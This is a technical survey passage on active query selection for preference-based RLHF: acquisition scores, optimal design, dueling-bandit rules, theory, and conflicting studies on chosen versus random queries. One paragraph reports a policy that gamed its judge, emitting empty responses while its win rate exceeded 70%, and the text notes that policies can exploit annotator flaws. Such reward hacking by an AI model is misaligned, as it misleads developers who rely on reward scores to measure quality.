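Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, let the whole network vary, but only in a few directions. They write its parameters as θ = Az + θ*, where θ* comes from a short initial training run, A is a fixed matrix and z is a short list of numbers. After each label, an extended Kalman filter (a standard method for tracking an unknown quantity from noisy measurements) updates the estimate of z and its uncertainty. They can then draw as many reward models as they need from this estimate without training each one. Their experiments used control tasks, so they don't show how well a few directions capture the uncertainty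 of a large language model. Dropout, which also takes little compute, gets varied predictions by switching off random parts of one network, but Zhou and Biyik cite evidence that it approximates the true uncertainty poorly.

### Disagreement and information gain

Suppose four ensemble members predict how likely an annotator is to prefer the first response in each of two pairs.

| | Pair 1 | Pair 2 |
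|---|---|---|
| Predictions of the four members | 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 0.1, 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 |
| Average prediction | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Predictive entropy | 1 bit | 1 bit |
| Variance across members | 0 | 0.16 |
| Information gain | 0 | 0.53 bits |

Predictive entropy depends only on the average prediction p̄:

H(p̄) = −p̄ · log₂ p̄ − (1 − p̄) · log₂(1 − p̄)

The ensemble's average prediction is 50% for both pairs, so its entropy is at the maximum of 1 bit for both and can't distinguish them. In pair 1, all four members predict that people are evenly split, and another vote won't change that. In pair 2, two members confidently expect people to prefer one answer and two expect them to prefer the other.

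Ensemble disagreement separates the pairs by measuring the variance of the M members' predictions p_m:

disagreement = average of (p_m − p̄)²

Christiano and colleagues sampled many pairs of clips and selected the ones with the highest variance. They called this a crude approximation and found that it made learning worse in some tasks. They thought the expected value of the information would be a better criterion in principle.

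The result also depends on whether disagreement is calculated from the members' probabilities or their votes. Zhou and Biyik describe disagreement as the variance of the predicted label (0 or 1). If the four predictions are 0.49, 0.51, 0.49 and 0.51, the votes split evenly and their variance is 0.25, which is the highest possible and the same as for pair 2. But the four probabilities are nearly identical, so a label would provide only about 0.0003 bits of information.

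Expected information gain subtracts the uncertainty that would remain even if the developer knew which member was right:

information gain = H(p̄) − average of H(p_m)

For pair 2, H(0.1) and H(0.9) are both 0.47 bits, so the gain is 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits. Bayes' rule gives the same result. Members 2 and 4 together start with a 50% chance of being right, which rises to 90% if the annotator prefers the first response and falls to 10% otherwise. For pair 1, neither label changes the chances.

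Variance and information gain usually rank pairs similarly, but not always. Predictions of 0.4, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.6 have a variance of 0.010 and a gain of 0.03 bits. Predictions of 0.85, 0.99, 0.85 and 0.99 have half the variance (0.005) but almost twice the gain (0.06 bits). The difference between 0.85 and 0.99 matters more because a vote against the favourite, though rare, is 15 times as likely under the first prediction as under the second, so it is strong evidence for the first.

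### Optimal design

Statisticians faced the same problem long before language models, when they had to decide which experiments to run. For a reward that is linear in its features, the survey by Liu and colleagues gives one comparison's contribution to the Fisher information as

I(q) = p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ

Here p is the predicted preference. Δφ Δφᵀ is the outer product of the feature difference with itself, a matrix that represents the direction and size of the difference. The factor p(1 − p) is 0.25 for an even pair (p = 0.5), 0.09 when p is 0.9 and about 0.01 when p is 0.99.

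A D-optimal design selects the comparisons whose contributions add up to the matrix with the largest determinant. This minimises the volume of the region in which the weights η are likely to lie. If the existing labels have information I, one more comparison multiplies the determinant by

1 + p(1 − p) · Δφᵀ I⁻¹ Δφ

The best single query has an unpredictable outcome and a reward difference that the existing labels leave uncertain. Suppose the reward has two features, and the labels so far provide an information of 100 about the first feature's weight and 4 about the second's. A pair that differs by 2 in the first feature, with p at 0.5, multiplies the determinant by 1.01. A pair that differs by 1 in the second feature, with p at 0.9, multiplies it by 1.02. The design therefore selects the second pair, even though its outcome is easier to predict.

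A pair can be more informative when people clearly prefer one response than when they are evenly split. If all pairs differed in only one feature, a comparison would provide the most information about that feature's weight when people preferred one response about 92% of the time. An evenly split pair would have no feature difference and so reveal nothing about the weight, while a much larger difference would make the outcome too predictable. Shen and colleagues similarly recommend pairs with moderate reward differences that also cover a wide range of features.

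Developers usually order labels in batches, and the pairs with the highest individual scores may be nearly identical. The determinant accounts for this overlap, but finding the best batch is impractical because there are more than 10¹⁶⁶ ways to choose 64 pairs from 10,000. Shen and colleagues approximate the best batch by starting with the whole pool, calculating how much the determinant would change if each pair had slightly more weight, and selecting the pairs with the largest effect. This is fast, but two near-duplicates get nearly the same score and can both enter the batch. Updating the information matrix after each selection avoids this but takes more computation.

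A simpler rule leaves out p(1 − p) and maximises the determinant of the summed outer products. It needs features but no reward model, so a developer can choose all the comparisons before buying any labels.

The information from a comparison also depends on the annotator. Liu and colleagues describe models in which annotator j chooses the first response with probability p = σ(β_j · Δr), where Δr is the reward difference and a higher β_j means more consistent choices. A comparison then contributes β_j² · p(1 − p) · Δφ Δφᵀ. For a close pair, an annotator with β_j = 2 provides four times as much information as one with β_j = 1. When Δr is 3, the less consistent annotator provides more than four times as much, because the more consistent one almost always picks the better response, which reveals little about how much better it is.

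Zhao and Jun object that classical designs consider only how uncertain a reward difference is, not whether the uncertainty affects the ranking. Suppose one pair's reward difference lies between 1 and 5 and another's lies between −0.3 and 0.5. A G-optimal design, which reduces the largest uncertainty, would concentrate on the first pair, although its ranking is already clear. Zhao and Jun divide each pair's uncertainty by the size of its reward difference, so their design prioritises the second pair. This suits a developer who wants high accuracy, but policy gradient training also uses the size of the difference, which is still highly uncertain for the first pair.

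### Rules that look for the best response

A label can be informative about a response the policy should never give, so dueling bandit methods, which learn from repeated comparisons between pairs of options, concentrate on responses that might be the best. Dwaracherla and colleagues compare three ways of choosing two of the 100 candidate responses.

- Boltzmann exploration needs only one reward model. It draws two different candidates, each with probability proportional to e^(r/τ). A low temperature τ concentrates the choice on the highest scores, and a very high one makes it random.
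- Infomax selects the pair with the highest variance in predicted preference across the reward functions, which is ensemble disagreement again. (The paper's pseudocode prints the preference as R/(R + R′), but its training loss uses exponentials of the rewards, as the Bradley-Terry model does.)
- Double Thompson sampling draws one reward function at random and takes the candidate with the highest score under it. It then draws further reward functions until one of them has a different favourite. If none does after a set number of tries, it picks the second candidate at random.

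The four-member example shows how these rules diverge. Let both pairs be responses to the same prompt, with A and B as pair 1 and C and D as pair 2, and let the members give these scores:

| Response | Members 1 and 3 | Members 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| B | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| C | 0 | 2.2 |
| D | 2.2 | 0 |

The next table shows which of the six possible pairs each rule selects. In the last column, every member scores C and D 2 points higher, which leaves the predictions for pairs 1 and 2 unchanged. The members' ties between A and B are broken at random, and rules that need a single score use the members' average.

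| Rule | Scores as above | C and D 2 points higher |
|---|---|---|
| Predictive entropy | A–B or C–D | A–B or C–D |
| Disagreement, infomax or information gain | C–D | C–D |
| D-optimal design | C–D | C–D |
| Boltzmann at a very low temperature | A–B | C–D |
| Double Thompson sampling | A–B | C–D |
| Largest predicted gap | A or B with C or D | A or B with C or D |

The entry for D-optimal design assumes that the four members are draws from a Bayesian last layer, so that their spread reflects Δφᵀ I⁻¹ Δφ.

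With the original scores, every member ranks A and B above C and D. Infomax compares C and D, which the policy should avoid, so the label is worthwhile only if it also improves predictions for other prompts. Double Thompson sampling compares A and B, which all members consider equally good, so the label adds no information. Once C and D score higher, two members rank C best and two rank D best. Comparing C and D then both informs the reward model and helps to identify the best response.

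Dwaracherla and colleagues argue that infomax can waste labels by refining its estimate of a response already known to be poor. Double Thompson sampling did better in their simulation, but they tested with best-of-100, which favours methods that find the best response. A developer who wants a reward model for many later policies may care more about responses that are not the current policy's best.

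Optimistic methods search for good responses as part of training. Among reward functions that fit the labels about equally well, they favour one under which some policy would earn a very high reward, and the policy then moves towards responses that might be good. Li and Yan (2025), in *Towards Efficient Online Exploration for Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, show that this can fail if the method then compares the wrong responses. For example, an earlier method, VPO, favours responses whose reward is uncertain relative to a fixed reference distribution, but it samples both responses in the next comparison from the new policy.

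In Li and Yan's example, one response has a reward of 1 and two have a reward of 0. VPO may keep comparing the two zero-reward responses with each other and never learn how they compare with the good one. With rewards between 0 and 1 and β at 0.1, the policy has at least a 16% chance of staying 0.5 or more below the best achievable objective for about 11,000 rounds. To avoid this, Li and Yan compare a response from the latest policy with one from the policy before it. Always comparing against the original policy doesn't solve the problem, because if that policy mostly gives poor responses, the new response nearly always wins and the label adds little information.

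### Scores from the policy itself

With DPO, a developer can calculate acquisition scores from the policy's implicit reward, r̂ = β · log(π/π_ref). Muldrew and colleagues first rank prompts by the entropy of the policy's answers, which they estimate from N sampled responses:

entropy ≈ −(1/N) · Σ log π(yₙ | x)

This measures how varied the answers are, not how uncertain the preference is. Each logarithm is a sum over tokens, so prompts that call for long answers tend to rank higher. Shen and colleagues credit Muldrew and colleagues with sampling by preference entropy, which is a different quantity.

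Muldrew and colleagues then rank the response pairs by |r̂(x, y₁) − r̂(x, y₂)| and label those with the largest gaps, hoping to find cases where the policy is confidently wrong. DPO weights each update by σ(r̂(rejected) − r̂(chosen)). With a gap of 3, the weight is 0.95 if the label contradicts the policy's ranking and 0.05 if it agrees, while a pair with no gap always has a weight of 0.5. A pair with a large gap therefore gets a higher weight on average only if the policy ranks such pairs wrongly more than half the time. Muldrew and colleagues expect frequent errors early in training. In the first round, though, the policy is identical to its starting point, so every implicit reward is zero and the pairs can't be ranked by gap.

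Lin, Verma and colleagues (2025), in *ActiveDPO*, use gradients, which differ between responses even when the implicit rewards are all zero. The gradient of r̂ shows how a small change in each of the policy's parameters would change the reward. If g is the difference between two responses' gradients, and V is the sum of g gᵀ over the pairs already selected, then

score = √(gᵀ V⁻¹ g)

This score has the same form as the uncertainty of a Bayesian last layer, with gradients in place of features. A pair scores highly if its gradient difference is unlike those of earlier pairs. The score has no p(1 − p) factor, so it doesn't penalise pairs with a predictable outcome. Lin and colleagues update V after every selection, which discourages near-duplicates within a batch.

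A full gradient has one number for each model parameter, so the team calculates gradients only for a small set of added parameters and compresses them by random projection to, for example, 8,192 numbers. They also rescale every gradient to the same magnitude, because longer texts tend to have smaller gradients and the rule would otherwise favour short answers.

### What the theory guarantees

Theoretical results promise either that a method needs few labels (low label complexity) or that its policies lose little while it learns (low regret). Zhao and Jun prove a result about labels. Their algorithm ranks every pair in the pool correctly with probability at least 1 − δ, and the number of labels it needs is roughly proportional to

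log(1/δ) · the largest value of (uncertainty / reward difference)² among the pairs

They also prove a lower bound for any algorithm, and the result above matches it up to a factor that depends on how large the reward differences can be.

The formula accounts for the difficulty of the pool, but one nearly tied pair can largely determine its value. All else being equal, a pair that splits people 50.1% to 49.9% needs about 10,000 times as many labels as one that splits them 60% to 40%, although ranking the closer pair wrongly would do almost no harm. The result assumes that no pair is exactly tied and that the true reward is a weighted sum of known features. It guarantees only accuracy on a fixed pool, and Razin and colleagues showed that such accuracy does not ensure fast policy training.

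Li and Yan measure regret on the KL-penalised objective and bound its total over T rounds by a term of order T^((β+1)/(β+2)), where β is the KL coefficient. When β is 0.1, the exponent is about 0.52, so 100 times as many rounds reduce the bound on average regret per round by a factor of about nine.

Their proof covers a single prompt with a fixed list of A possible responses and does not assume that similar responses have similar rewards. The full regret bound includes a term proportional to A²√T, where T is the number of comparisons. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the bound is no better than the worst possible regret until T exceeds A⁴, which is 100 million comparisons for a list of only 100 responses. A language model can write far more than 100 responses, so the result is useful for showing which pairs to compare but not for predicting how many labels a developer needs.

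Linear rewards avoid this dependence on the number of responses, because each label then provides information about every response with related features. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, assume a linear reward with known features and add a bonus to DPO for pairs that past comparisons cover poorly:

bonus radius = c · √(Δφᵀ V⁻¹ Δφ)

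V is the sum of Δφ Δφᵀ over past comparisons, plus a small constant matrix. With a suitable c, the true reward difference lies within this radius of the estimate with high probability. But c grows quickly with the range of possible rewards. One of its factors is about 5 if reward differences can reach 1, and about 150 if they can reach 5. In practice, Zhang and colleagues replace c with a value that keeps the typical bonus the same size throughout training. Unlike the radius in the proof, this bonus doesn't shrink as labels accumulate, but it still favours neglected kinds of response.

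Lin and colleagues drop the linear assumption. Their bound applies to very wide, fully connected networks, and they argue that it extends to the transformers used for language models. Their practical method departs further from the proof by compressing and rescaling the gradients.

Fixed features are a strong assumption for a reward model that is still learning. Dwaracherla and colleagues satisfy it by freezing the backbone, but the network they put on top is not linear. Shen and colleagues apply linear theory to the last layer of a network whose features change whenever it retrains, so the information from earlier labels has to be recalculated each time. Liu and colleagues note that nobody has fully studied how well such local approximations work for deep reward models.

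## Whether chosen queries beat random ones

Two studies from early 2026 seem to disagree about whether choosing queries helps. At Google DeepMind, Asghari and colleagues matched ordinary RLHF with a tenth of the labels by collecting them during training and choosing which responses to compare. A month later, a team of university researchers reported that a published selection rule rarely beat random choice and often did worse. Both results can be right because the tenfold saving comes from several changes, only one of which is the choice of pairs, and because the two teams used very different selection rules.

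### Four ways to collect labels

Asghari and colleagues compared four algorithms that start from the same Gemma policy and collect up to 200,000 labels, one per prompt. They used the same Gemini-based reward model to supply the labels and to measure how often each trained policy's answers beat the starting policy's on 1,000 other prompts.

- Offline RLHF collects all its comparisons from the starting policy, fits a reward model to them and then trains the policy.
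- Periodic RLHF pauses after every 400 batches of 64 comparisons, retrains both models from scratch on all the labels so far, and collects the next comparisons from the new policy.
- Online RLHF updates both models after every batch. The current policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the annotator compares two of them drawn at random.
- Information-directed exploration works like online RLHF, but the annotator compares the two responses on which 100 reward functions disagree most.

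Information-directed exploration reached the same win rate with fewer than 20,000 labels as offline RLHF did with 200,000. The comparison with online RLHF, which draws random pairs from the same kind of pool, isolates the benefit of choosing pairs. In the published curves, online RLHF does much better than offline RLHF, and information-directed exploration does better still. The paper gives a figure only for the total saving over offline RLHF, not for the part that comes from choosing pairs.

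If online RLHF needed 50,000 labels to reach the same win rate, collecting labels online would reduce the number needed by a factor of four, and choosing pairs would reduce it by a further factor of 2.5. These factors multiply, so the total reduction would be tenfold.

Online and offline RLHF also differ in more than the source of their labels. The offline policy trains on random pairs of its own responses. The online policy also trains on the highest- and lowest-scoring of its 16 responses, and after each labelled batch it trains on 64 more prompts without labels. Its training signal for each response also includes a small positive number ε, which the team calls an affirmative nudge:

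signal = P(this response preferred to the other) − 1/2 + ε

If the reward model gives one response a 60% chance of winning, the signals for the two responses are +0.10 and −0.10 without the nudge. If the nudge ε is 0.01, they become +0.11 and −0.09, so training reinforces slightly more than it discourages. Without the nudge, online training improved the policy for a while and then ruined it. The offline algorithm has no nudge, so part of the online algorithm's lead may come from better policy training.

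Comparing periodic RLHF with offline RLHF could show what fresh responses add by themselves, because both train the policy in the same way. However, periodic RLHF doesn't collect comparisons from an updated policy until after 25,600 labels, so it is still identical to offline RLHF at 20,000 labels, where the paper measures the tenfold saving.

The last two algorithms differ mainly in how they choose pairs. Information-directed exploration also uses a small neural network on top of the language model instead of online RLHF's linear layer, but the team found that this network did not improve the other algorithms. The higher win rate is therefore good evidence that the chosen pairs were more useful than random ones in this simulation.

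Choosing queries by disagreement may help because it avoids pairs of responses that mean nearly the same thing, rather than because it finds uncertain preferences. For a prompt that asked whether a remark about drinking water was positive or negative, the pair with the least disagreement was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment." The pair with the most was "positive" and "Neutral." A label on the first pair teaches the reward model almost nothing about sentiment. Asghari and colleagues chose these examples with the initial reward model, before it had learned from any labels. Its reward functions had random weights, so they could disagree only because the language model represented the two responses differently.

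A rule that compared the two least similar responses might therefore achieve part of the gain, but the team did not report testing one. If a share d of random pairs are uninformative near-duplicates, avoiding them reduces the number of queries needed by a factor of 1/(1 − d). If d is one half, this halves the number of queries, and any larger reduction would have to come from something else.

### The thousandfold projection

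The paper also projects that information-directed exploration with 1 million labels would match offline RLHF with 1 billion. This is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the following formula to each algorithm's win rate w after n labels:

w(n) = 1 − 0.5 · (n/a)^(−b)

The constants a and b differ between algorithms, and a larger b means faster improvement. The saving grows in proportion to n^(b₁/b₀ − 1), where b₁ is the value of b for information-directed exploration and b₀ is the value for offline RLHF. A tenfold saving at 20,000 labels and a thousandfold saving at 1 million imply that b₁ is about 2.2 times b₀. If b₁ were only twice b₀, the projected saving at 1 million labels would be 500-fold.

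The experiments stopped at 200,000 labels, so the offline curve would have to keep its shape while the number of labels grew another 5,000-fold. The formula also assumes that both win rates approach 100%. If offline RLHF levelled off at a lower win rate, no number of labels would let it catch up, and the saving would be undefined.

Comparing methods by how many labels they need can also make a modest difference in quality look large. Aouad and colleagues found that the best gold score under best-of-n grew roughly with the square root of the logarithm of the number of comparisons. If RLHF followed the same pattern, going from 20,000 to 200,000 labels would increase the gold gain by only 11%. A method that needs a tenth as many labels as another would then achieve a gold gain only about 11% higher when both use 20,000 labels.

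### Earlier results in favour

Dwaracherla and colleagues, some of whom also worked on the later study, had already found that pairs chosen by uncertainty improve a reward model faster than random pairs. They kept the policy fixed, so the later study adds evidence that the advantage holds when the policy trains on the reward model's scores.

Melo, Tigas and colleagues (2024) used human labels in *Deep Bayesian Active Learning for Preference Modeling in Large Language Models*. They found that selecting by uncertainty alone picks many similar comparisons, so their rule also favours prompts unlike those already chosen. On public datasets in which people had compared summaries, it needed 33% to 68% fewer labels than random selection. They measured how well the reward model predicted human choices, and did not train a policy.

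Muldrew and colleagues trained policies with DPO on up to 768 labels. GPT-4 labelled the pairs and judged the results. The table shows win rates averaged over nine random seeds. The win rates for film reviews are against the starting policy, and those for Reddit posts are against human-written summaries.

| Task and number of labels | Random | Varied answers | Largest reward gap | Both criteria |
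|---|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, 256 | 76% | 74% | 82% | 81% |
| Film reviews, 512 | 84% | 84% | 87% | 89% |
| Film reviews, 768 | 88% | 89% | 90% | 92% |
| Summaries, 384 | 55% | 56% | 58% | 59% |
| Summaries, 512 | 56% | 58% | 60% | 59% |

In tests on policies with about 800 million parameters, choosing the prompts on which the policy's answers varied most was no better than random choice for film reviews and at most slightly better for summaries. Choosing the pairs of answers with the largest gap in implicit reward helped more. For film reviews, training on 512 labelled pairs chosen by both criteria worked about as well as training on 768 chosen at random.

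### The same rule with newer models

In *Random Is Hard to Beat* (2026), Oh, Lee and colleagues tested the two-criteria rule again on policies of 1.7 to 7 billion parameters from the Llama, Qwen and Gemma families. They first fine-tuned each policy on example answers from either the harmlessness part of HH-RLHF, its helpfulness part, or UltraFeedback. They then trained it with online DPO, in which the current policy writes the responses to be compared. Judging from their settings, each run used about 10,000 labelled pairs.

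During training, one of three reward models or a model from OpenAI's GPT-5 family supplied the labels, again in place of people. The same model scored the trained policy's win rate against its starting point. The reward models were DeBERTa (weak), Skywork (strong) and Beaver (specialised in safety). The team also tracked accuracy on standard benchmarks to detect policies that won comparisons while losing general ability.

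This precaution was necessary. In one run with Gemma-2B and Beaver, the average response shrank from 206 characters to zero by step 500. All 16 responses the team examined were empty, yet the win rate had risen above 70%.

The experiment covered 27 combinations of dataset, policy and judge, with three random seeds each. Random selection had the higher average win rate in 17 combinations and active selection in 10. In seven combinations, benchmark accuracy fell by more than 9 points on average under one or both methods. The averages and the spread between seeds suggest that usually one of the three runs had collapsed. We calculated the next table from the other 20 combinations.

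| Annotator and judge | Combinations | Random selection ahead | Average lead of random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beaver | 2 | 0 | −0.8 points |
| DeBERTa | 6 | 6 | 7.5 points |
| Skywork | 6 | 4 | 4.1 points |
| GPT-5 family | 6 | 6 | 7.6 points |

Active selection led in four combinations, by at most 2 points. Random selection led by more than 4 points in 11 combinations. When the full GPT-5 model judged Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, the policy trained on random pairs beat its starting point 54.7% of the time. The policy trained on actively selected pairs did so 49.0% of the time, so training had not improved it.

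Oh and colleagues conclude that active selection offers little or no benefit over random sampling. Their results support a harsher conclusion about this particular rule, which often did worse than random sampling. A rule that merely failed to identify informative pairs would do about as well as random choice, so this one must have favoured pairs that were less useful than average.

They also suggest that active selection may prevent collapse in settings prone to it. If each large average drop reflects one failed run, about six of the 81 runs with random queries collapsed, compared with about three of the 81 with active selection. A difference this small could easily be due to chance. With Llama-3.2-3B and DeBERTa on UltraFeedback, the collapse occurred under active selection instead.

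The selection rule also lengthened each cycle of choosing, labelling and training from 9 seconds to 181. This twentyfold increase is hard to justify when an AI model supplies cheap labels, but much easier when people do the labelling. At an illustrative $4 an hour for the graphics processor, the extra 172 seconds would cost about 19 cents, while Wu and colleagues paid their annotators about $1.65 per question. A rule that saved even one human label per cycle would therefore save more money than it cost, at least for policies of this size.

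### Why large reward gaps stop helping

Lin and colleagues tested the same rule alongside their own gradient-based one, ActiveDPO. In each round they drew 1,000 prompts, generated three responses to each, and selected 50 of the 3,000 possible pairs. Reward models trained on human preferences labelled these pairs and scored the final policies. The methods differed only in how they selected pairs, except for one other baseline that did not generate new responses.

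The reward-gap rule worked well with Gemma-2B but did worse than random selection with Llama-2-7B, where it helped in the first round and fell behind later. Lin and colleagues offer a plausible explanation. At first, the policy's implicit reward is unreliable, so a large gap often marks a pair that the policy confidently ranks wrongly. As training corrects these mistakes, a large gap increasingly marks a pair that the policy already ranks correctly.

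DPO learns little from pairs with a large gap in implicit reward, because it gives almost no weight to a label that agrees with the policy's ranking. If the policy ranks only 10% of the selected pairs wrongly, pairs with a gap of 3 get an average weight of 0.14, compared with 0.5 for pairs with no gap. Most of the annotation budget then goes to pairs the policy already ranks correctly.

This could explain why the rule helped Muldrew and colleagues, who used fewer than 800 labels, but did so poorly in Oh and colleagues' longer runs. The training procedures also differed. Muldrew and colleagues restarted from the original policy after each batch and retrained it on all the labels collected so far, so labels from the useful early rounds kept influencing the result. Oh and colleagues trained continuously and used each label for only four updates.

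ActiveDPO beat random selection across the models and datasets that Lin and colleagues tried, though in one setting it was about level with the other methods by the final round. They expect selection methods to differ little on very noisy data, and to differ less with larger models. They scored the policies on only 100 prompts per task, so small differences between methods mean little.

### Older ablations and human labels

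In *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences*, Christiano and colleagues tested online label collection and the choice of queries separately by removing one component of their method at a time. They used synthetic labels derived from each task's true reward, with 700 labels for each simulated robot task and 5,500 for each Atari game. Random queries sometimes worked better than those chosen by ensemble disagreement.

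Collecting all the queries at the start of training hurt performance more consistently. The reward model captured only part of the task because it was not trained on behaviour that the agent learned later. In Pong, the agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which led to extremely long rallies. These results suggest that collecting queries throughout training helps more reliably than choosing them selectively, although the agents were not language models.

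Zhou and Biyik ran one of the few comparisons with human labels, also on control tasks. With synthetic labels and 60 queries per task, choosing queries by information gain significantly beat choosing them at random for three of their five ways of estimating uncertainty. None of the five significantly beat random selection when the preferences came from crowd-sourced annotators.

This result is weaker evidence against active learning than it seems, because none of the reward models predicted the human labels well, whichever queries they were trained on. Zhou and Biyik suspect that the annotators had different preferences, which the methods can't represent because they assume one reward shared by all annotators. If so, better queries could not have made the models fit well.

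| Study | Who or what supplied the labels | What the study measured | Chosen compared with random queries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asghari and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini 1.5 Pro | Trained policy | Better |
| Dwaracherla and colleagues | Reward model based on Gemini Pro | Best-of-100 responses | Better |
| Melo and colleagues | People | Prediction of human choices | Better |
| Muldrew and colleagues | GPT-4 | Trained policy | Better by a few points |
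| Lin and colleagues | Reward models trained on human preferences | Trained policy | Better with ActiveDPO, inconsistent with the reward-gap rule |
| Oh and colleagues | Three reward models and the GPT-5 family | Trained policy | Usually worse |
| Christiano and colleagues | True task reward | Trained agent | Worse in some tasks |
| Zhou and Biyik | True task reward | Prediction of labels | Better for three of five methods |
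| Zhou and Biyik | People | Prediction of labels | No better |

Only two rows involve human labels. Their results conflict, and neither measures a trained language model. These studies therefore provide no direct evidence about the outcome developers care about most, which is how well a language model performs when trained on labels bought from people.

### Which explanations fit

Differences between selection rules explain more of the disagreement than anything else. Lin and colleagues got different results from two rules using the same models, data and annotators. Zhou and Biyik changed the rule but kept the same uncertainty estimate. Active selection did at least as well as random selection for all five methods when the rule was information gain. It did not beat random selection for the two best methods when the rule was disagreement or predictive entropy.

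Their disagreement rule counts predicted votes, so it can overrate near-ties. The variance of predicted probabilities, which Asghari and colleagues use, doesn't have this problem. Muldrew and colleagues use the reward gap, which doesn't estimate epistemic uncertainty because it comes from a single model.

A better estimate of uncertainty doesn't guarantee a larger benefit from choosing queries. In a test on one control task, the Kalman filter of Zhou and Biyik had the lowest calibration error, so its stated probabilities best matched how often it was right. Yet across all 12 tasks, choosing queries raised the filter's score on their measure of learning speed by only 0.01, which was not statistically significant, while it raised an ordinary ensemble's score by 0.12. The filter already learned faster with random queries than the ensemble did with chosen ones, by about 0.04 according to our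 calculation from their published differences.

The strength of the baseline also matters in the DeepMind study, because the tenfold saving is relative to offline RLHF. A developer who already collects fresh labels throughout training already has some of that saving. The baseline in the study by Oh and colleagues already had fresh responses, so there was less to gain. This can explain why an advantage for chosen queries would be small, but not why they often did worse than random ones.

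Oh and colleagues propose that modern policies write responses so varied and relevant that any pair is informative. If this were generally true, choosing pairs would not have helped Asghari and colleagues, whose 9-billion-parameter policy also wrote fresh responses. Their example of two equivalent answers shows that a pool of 16 can still contain pairs hardly worth labelling. Variety in the pool could even make selection more useful, if some pairs are much more informative than others.

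Random label errors make both chosen and random queries less informative. For example, half of an ensemble might predict a preference probability of 0.1 for a contested pair and the other half 0.9, while the predictions for a milder pair are 0.4 and 0.6. If annotators' answers flip 25% of the time, the information gain falls from 0.53 to 0.12 bits for the contested pair and from 0.029 to 0.007 bits for the milder one. The contested pair is still about 16 times as informative. With a small budget, though, variation between runs may hide this advantage.

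Noise does more harm when it is concentrated in the pairs that the rule selects. If an ensemble assumes that everyone has the same preferences, its members may keep disagreeing about pairs on which people differ, and an active learner would then keep requesting labels that don't resolve the disagreement. This could have contributed to the failure with crowd-sourced labels. However, Melo and colleagues also used labels from several people and still found a large saving, so human disagreement doesn't always cancel the benefit of choosing queries.

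Prompt selection alone is unlikely to explain Oh and colleagues' result. The rule they tested also chooses prompts, which can skew the mix of requests the policy trains on. But the methods of Lin and colleagues and of Melo and colleagues select across prompts and still beat random selection, and choosing prompts by entropy did no clear harm in Muldrew and colleagues' results.

The label budget alone doesn't explain the mixed results either. Chosen queries beat random ones with 60 labels, with several hundred and with 20,000, but lost with about 10,000. The effect of budget probably depends on the rule used to choose queries. A reward gap becomes less useful as the policy improves, whereas a good estimate of epistemic uncertainty changes with every label and can change which queries are chosen next.

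### An experiment that would separate them

A decisive experiment would change one component at a time in the same training pipeline. The online algorithm of Asghari and colleagues would suit this because it can already switch between random and chosen pairs. Every run should use the same starting policy, the same nudge and the same number of policy updates per label.

| Comparison | What the difference would measure |
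|---|---|
| Random pairs from the starting policy or from the current policy | The value of fresh responses |
| Random pairs or the two least similar responses | The value of variety, without any estimate of uncertainty |
| The two least similar responses or the pair with the highest ensemble variance | The value of the uncertainty estimate |
| The highest ensemble variance or the largest reward gap | The effect of the selection rule |
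| Random or chosen prompts, with the same rule for pairs | The effect of changing the mix of prompts |

Researchers could first run all five comparisons with simulated annotators, at several budgets and with different shares of flipped labels. The simulated annotator should not also be used to evaluate the policies, since a policy can learn to exploit the annotator's flaws.

The next step would be to repeat the most informative comparisons with human labellers. Testing four ways of choosing pairs from the current policy (random, least similar, highest variance and largest gap), with three seeds each and 5,000 labels per run, would take 60,000 labels. At $1.65 each, these would cost about $99,000, which is at the bottom of the range Lambert gives for preference-data budgets. Several people should also label a random sample of the pairs selected in each group, to show whether any rule tends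 to select pairs on which people disagree.

Different people should then compare the final policies' answers. Reliably detecting a 54% preference for one policy's answers takes about 1,200 votes on different prompts. The three seeds are just as important, because a single collapsed run could change the apparent winner in Oh and colleagues' experiments.

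## Whether queries should improve the reward model or the policy

Liu and colleagues describe active learning as a search for the comparisons that most improve the reward model's accuracy. But developers ultimately want a better policy, and the comparisons that most improve the reward model may not be the ones that most improve the policy.

Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, collected preference data with nine selection rules, then used the data to train reward models and, separately, to train policies with DPO. Some rules produced data that worked well for one purpose and badly for the other.

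### Rules that look for a large gap

Thirty open-weight models with 0.5 to 671 billion parameters each wrote one response to each of about 60,000 prompts. An ensemble of small networks on top of an existing reward model estimated each response's reward and the uncertainty of that estimate. For each prompt, a selection rule picked two of the 30 responses, and a language model, Qwen3-235B, labelled the pair in place of a person. It scored each response from 1 to 5 on four qualities, and the one with the higher average became the preferred response.

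A more accurate judge does not always produce a better policy. A Skywork reward model scored 83.9% on the RewardBench 2 benchmark, compared with 74.4% for Qwen3-235B. But policies trained on Skywork's labels did much worse in early experiments, so the team kept Qwen3-235B as the judge.

The two new rules, DeltaUCB and double reversed Thompson sampling (DRTS), look for pairs in which one response is much better than the other. Suppose the ensemble gives these estimates for four responses:

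| Response | Estimated reward | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3.0 | 2.8 to 3.2 |
| B | 2.8 | 2.5 to 3.1 |
| C | 0.5 | 0.2 to 0.8 |
| D | 0.8 | −0.2 to 1.8 |

DeltaUCB selects the pair with the largest plausible gap, measured from the top of one response's range to the bottom of the other's. Here it selects A and D, with a gap of 3.4. DRTS draws a random reward for each response from that response's range and picks the response with the highest draw. It then draws again and picks the response with the lowest, so it pairs A or B with C or D.

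Infomax selects C and D because the probability that people prefer C to D could be anywhere from 17% to 73%, the widest range of any pair. Ordinary double Thompson sampling selects A and B, the only two responses that could be the best.

### Policy gains and reward model gains

The team trained both the reward models and the policies from Tulu 3 8B SFT. In the table, the reward model gain is the increase in RewardBench 2 score, and the policy gain is the average increase across four benchmarks covering maths, instruction following, truthfulness and chat. Both gains are on a scale from 0 to 1. The gap is the average difference between the judge's scores for the preferred and rejected responses.

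| Selection rule | Gap | Policy gain | Reward model gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeltaQwen | 1.6 | +0.137 | +0.100 |
| DRTS | 2.8 | +0.127 | +0.312 |
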